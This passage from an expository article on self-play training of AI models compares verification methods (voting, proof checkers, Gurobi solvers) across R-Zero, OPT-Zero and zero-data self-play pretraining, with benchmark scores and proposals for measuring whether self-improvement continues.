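R-Zero's check is the weakest because training rewards a mistake if five of the solver's eight answers to a question share it. A proof checker prevents this, but it accepts proofs of pointless theorems as readily as proofs of useful ones, as the long disjunctions showed. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that someone who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python but would learn nothing of what programmers have put into real software.

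Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that systems improve themselves more when their checks are stronger, with formal verifiers at the top of the scale and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. Scores for systems that started from the same 4-billion-weight model fit this only loosely:

| System | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | AIME 2025 |
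|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.2% | 42.3% | 10.3% |
| R-Zero | 79.6% | 52.9% | 9.6% |
| Absolute Zero | 76.2% | 38.2% | 13.3% |
| SPICE | 78.0% | 51.9% | 19.1% |

R-Zero beat SPICE on four of the seven benchmarks Mishra used and lost on the other three, despite relying on a vote. But he trained R-Zero himself and took the other scores from publications, so the training budgets may differ. Absolute Zero also trained on code rather than mathematics questions, which makes its gain on MATH-500 more impressive than the table suggests. A vote may work well enough for a few rounds, while the model's most common answers are usually right, but fail later.

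*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPT-Zero. The proposer writes a planning problem in words, along with its mathematical form and the code to solve it. Gurobi, a standard optimisation program, finds the best value. The solver is given only the words and has to reconstruct the mathematics and the code. The difficulty is in translating the words into mathematics and code, whereas the mixed-integer generator that Singla and colleagues trained made problems whose numbers are hard for the optimisation program itself.

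The proposer gets no reward unless Gurobi can solve its problem. The reward then depends on whether the proposer's own code gives the right value and on the problem's structure, such as how many variables the constraints share. The target structure moves towards that of the problems the solver currently gets right 25–75% of the time. The system stores problems that the solver sometimes solves, limits how many can have the same form, and shows some of them to the proposer as examples.

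After 15 rounds, OPT-Zero's model with 8 billion weights solved 90.3 per cent of the problems in six benchmarks. The best earlier specialised model, which used 50,000 prepared examples, solved 90.4 per cent. On the hardest set of linear problems, however, OPT-Zero solved 58.6 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for the earlier model. Training the proposer helped OPT-Zero, whose overall score was 84.3 per cent without it. Jiang and colleagues report that their structural reward worked better than one based on the solver's success rate, which is consistent with the weak effect of that signal in Self-Play SWE-RL.

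Gurobi guarantees the answer to the mathematical problem, but it can't check whether the written description matches that problem. If the proposer left a constraint out of the description, the solver model could translate the description correctly and still be marked wrong. Discarding problems that the solver model never gets right probably removes many of these mismatches, along with some sound problems that are still too hard for it.

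### Learning from random programs

Every system described so far starts with a model already trained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a minimal language that can, in principle, express any computation. Each program produces a string of bytes, and the learner practises predicting the next byte.

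The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for strings that are hard to predict, but a program can make any string harder just by adding random bytes. This is the unguessable bit again. They chose a reward based on learning progress instead:

r = |⟨∇L, P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

Here ∇L is the slope of the learner's loss on the new string, which gives the direction that training on that string would move the weights. θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_past is its weights halfway through the run so far. P scales each weight by the size of the step the training algorithm would take. The brackets multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results.

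Suppose the learner has only two weights, P is 1 for both, and the first weight has moved by 3 while the second hasn't changed. A string that would push the first weight by 2 in the same direction scores 6. A string that would push only the second weight scores 0, because nothing has accumulated there. Random bytes tend to push the weights in directions like this, so they usually score low. A string that the learner already predicts perfectly also scores 0, because it wouldn't push either weight. The researchers chose this formula after trying several at small scale. Because it takes an absolute value, a string that would undo recent learning can score as highly as one that would extend it.

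The generator found programs for recognisable sequences, including the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Random sampling would have been expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. The learner, which never trained on natural data, also became better at predicting text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA. Its loss on each followed a curve of the form

L = E + A/C^α

where C is the computation spent and E is a floor that more computation doesn't lower. Learners that trained on randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly. Those that trained on artificial grammars did better on text and code but worse on images, music and sound.

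The fitted values of α were mostly similar to those for training on real data or somewhat higher, so the part of the loss above the floor shrinks about as quickly. This doesn't mean that the model predicts text as well as one trained on text. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish general patterns, such as copying and repetition, from facts about a particular world, which self-play cannot supply. They suggest the method as preparation for ordinary training. A network that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio data to finish training, compared with 496 million from random weights, although this excludes the self-play itself. The final difference in loss was small.

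The models had fewer than 25 million weights, hundreds of times fewer than the others in this section. "Zero data" is also not quite accurate, because the researchers used losses on real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. But the networks were not trained on human text, so the transfer must come almost entirely from the self-generated programs.

### Growth without a plateau

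Most of the runs are too short to show whether growth continues. Mishra's lasted 4 rounds, and Jiang and colleagues' lasted 15. Bailey and colleagues' run is more informative at 200 rounds, but their fitted curve levels off with about a third of the problems unsolved. Some of those problems may be impossible, since another language model did the final screening for false statements. The formula also has a built-in ceiling, so the fitted curve would level off eventually even if growth had no limit. A fairer analysis would fit curves with and without a ceiling to the first half of a run and compare how well each predicts the second half.

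The scores should come from problems that the system has never trained on or used as targets, including many that the starting model can't solve in thousands of attempts. They should measure success within a fixed number of attempts, because a running total of solved problems can't fall and may rise only because the system makes more attempts. Plain reinforcement learning should get the same total computation as self-play. Any fixed test eventually runs out of unsolved problems, so researchers would also need to keep adding harder ones from outside the self-play loop.

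Testing the proposer separately would help. Cowsik and colleagues saved copies of their generator during training, built sets of programs from the copies saved up to different points, and trained new learners on each set for the same number of tokens. Learners did better on natural data when their set included programs from later copies. Researchers could run the same test on a large language model by training fresh copies of the original solver on problems from rounds 50, 200 and 1,000. Each set should also include some problems from earlier rounds, because a fresh solver may need easier ones first. If the sets with later problems stopped producing better solvers, the proposer would have run out of useful problems, even if its own solver was still improving through practice.
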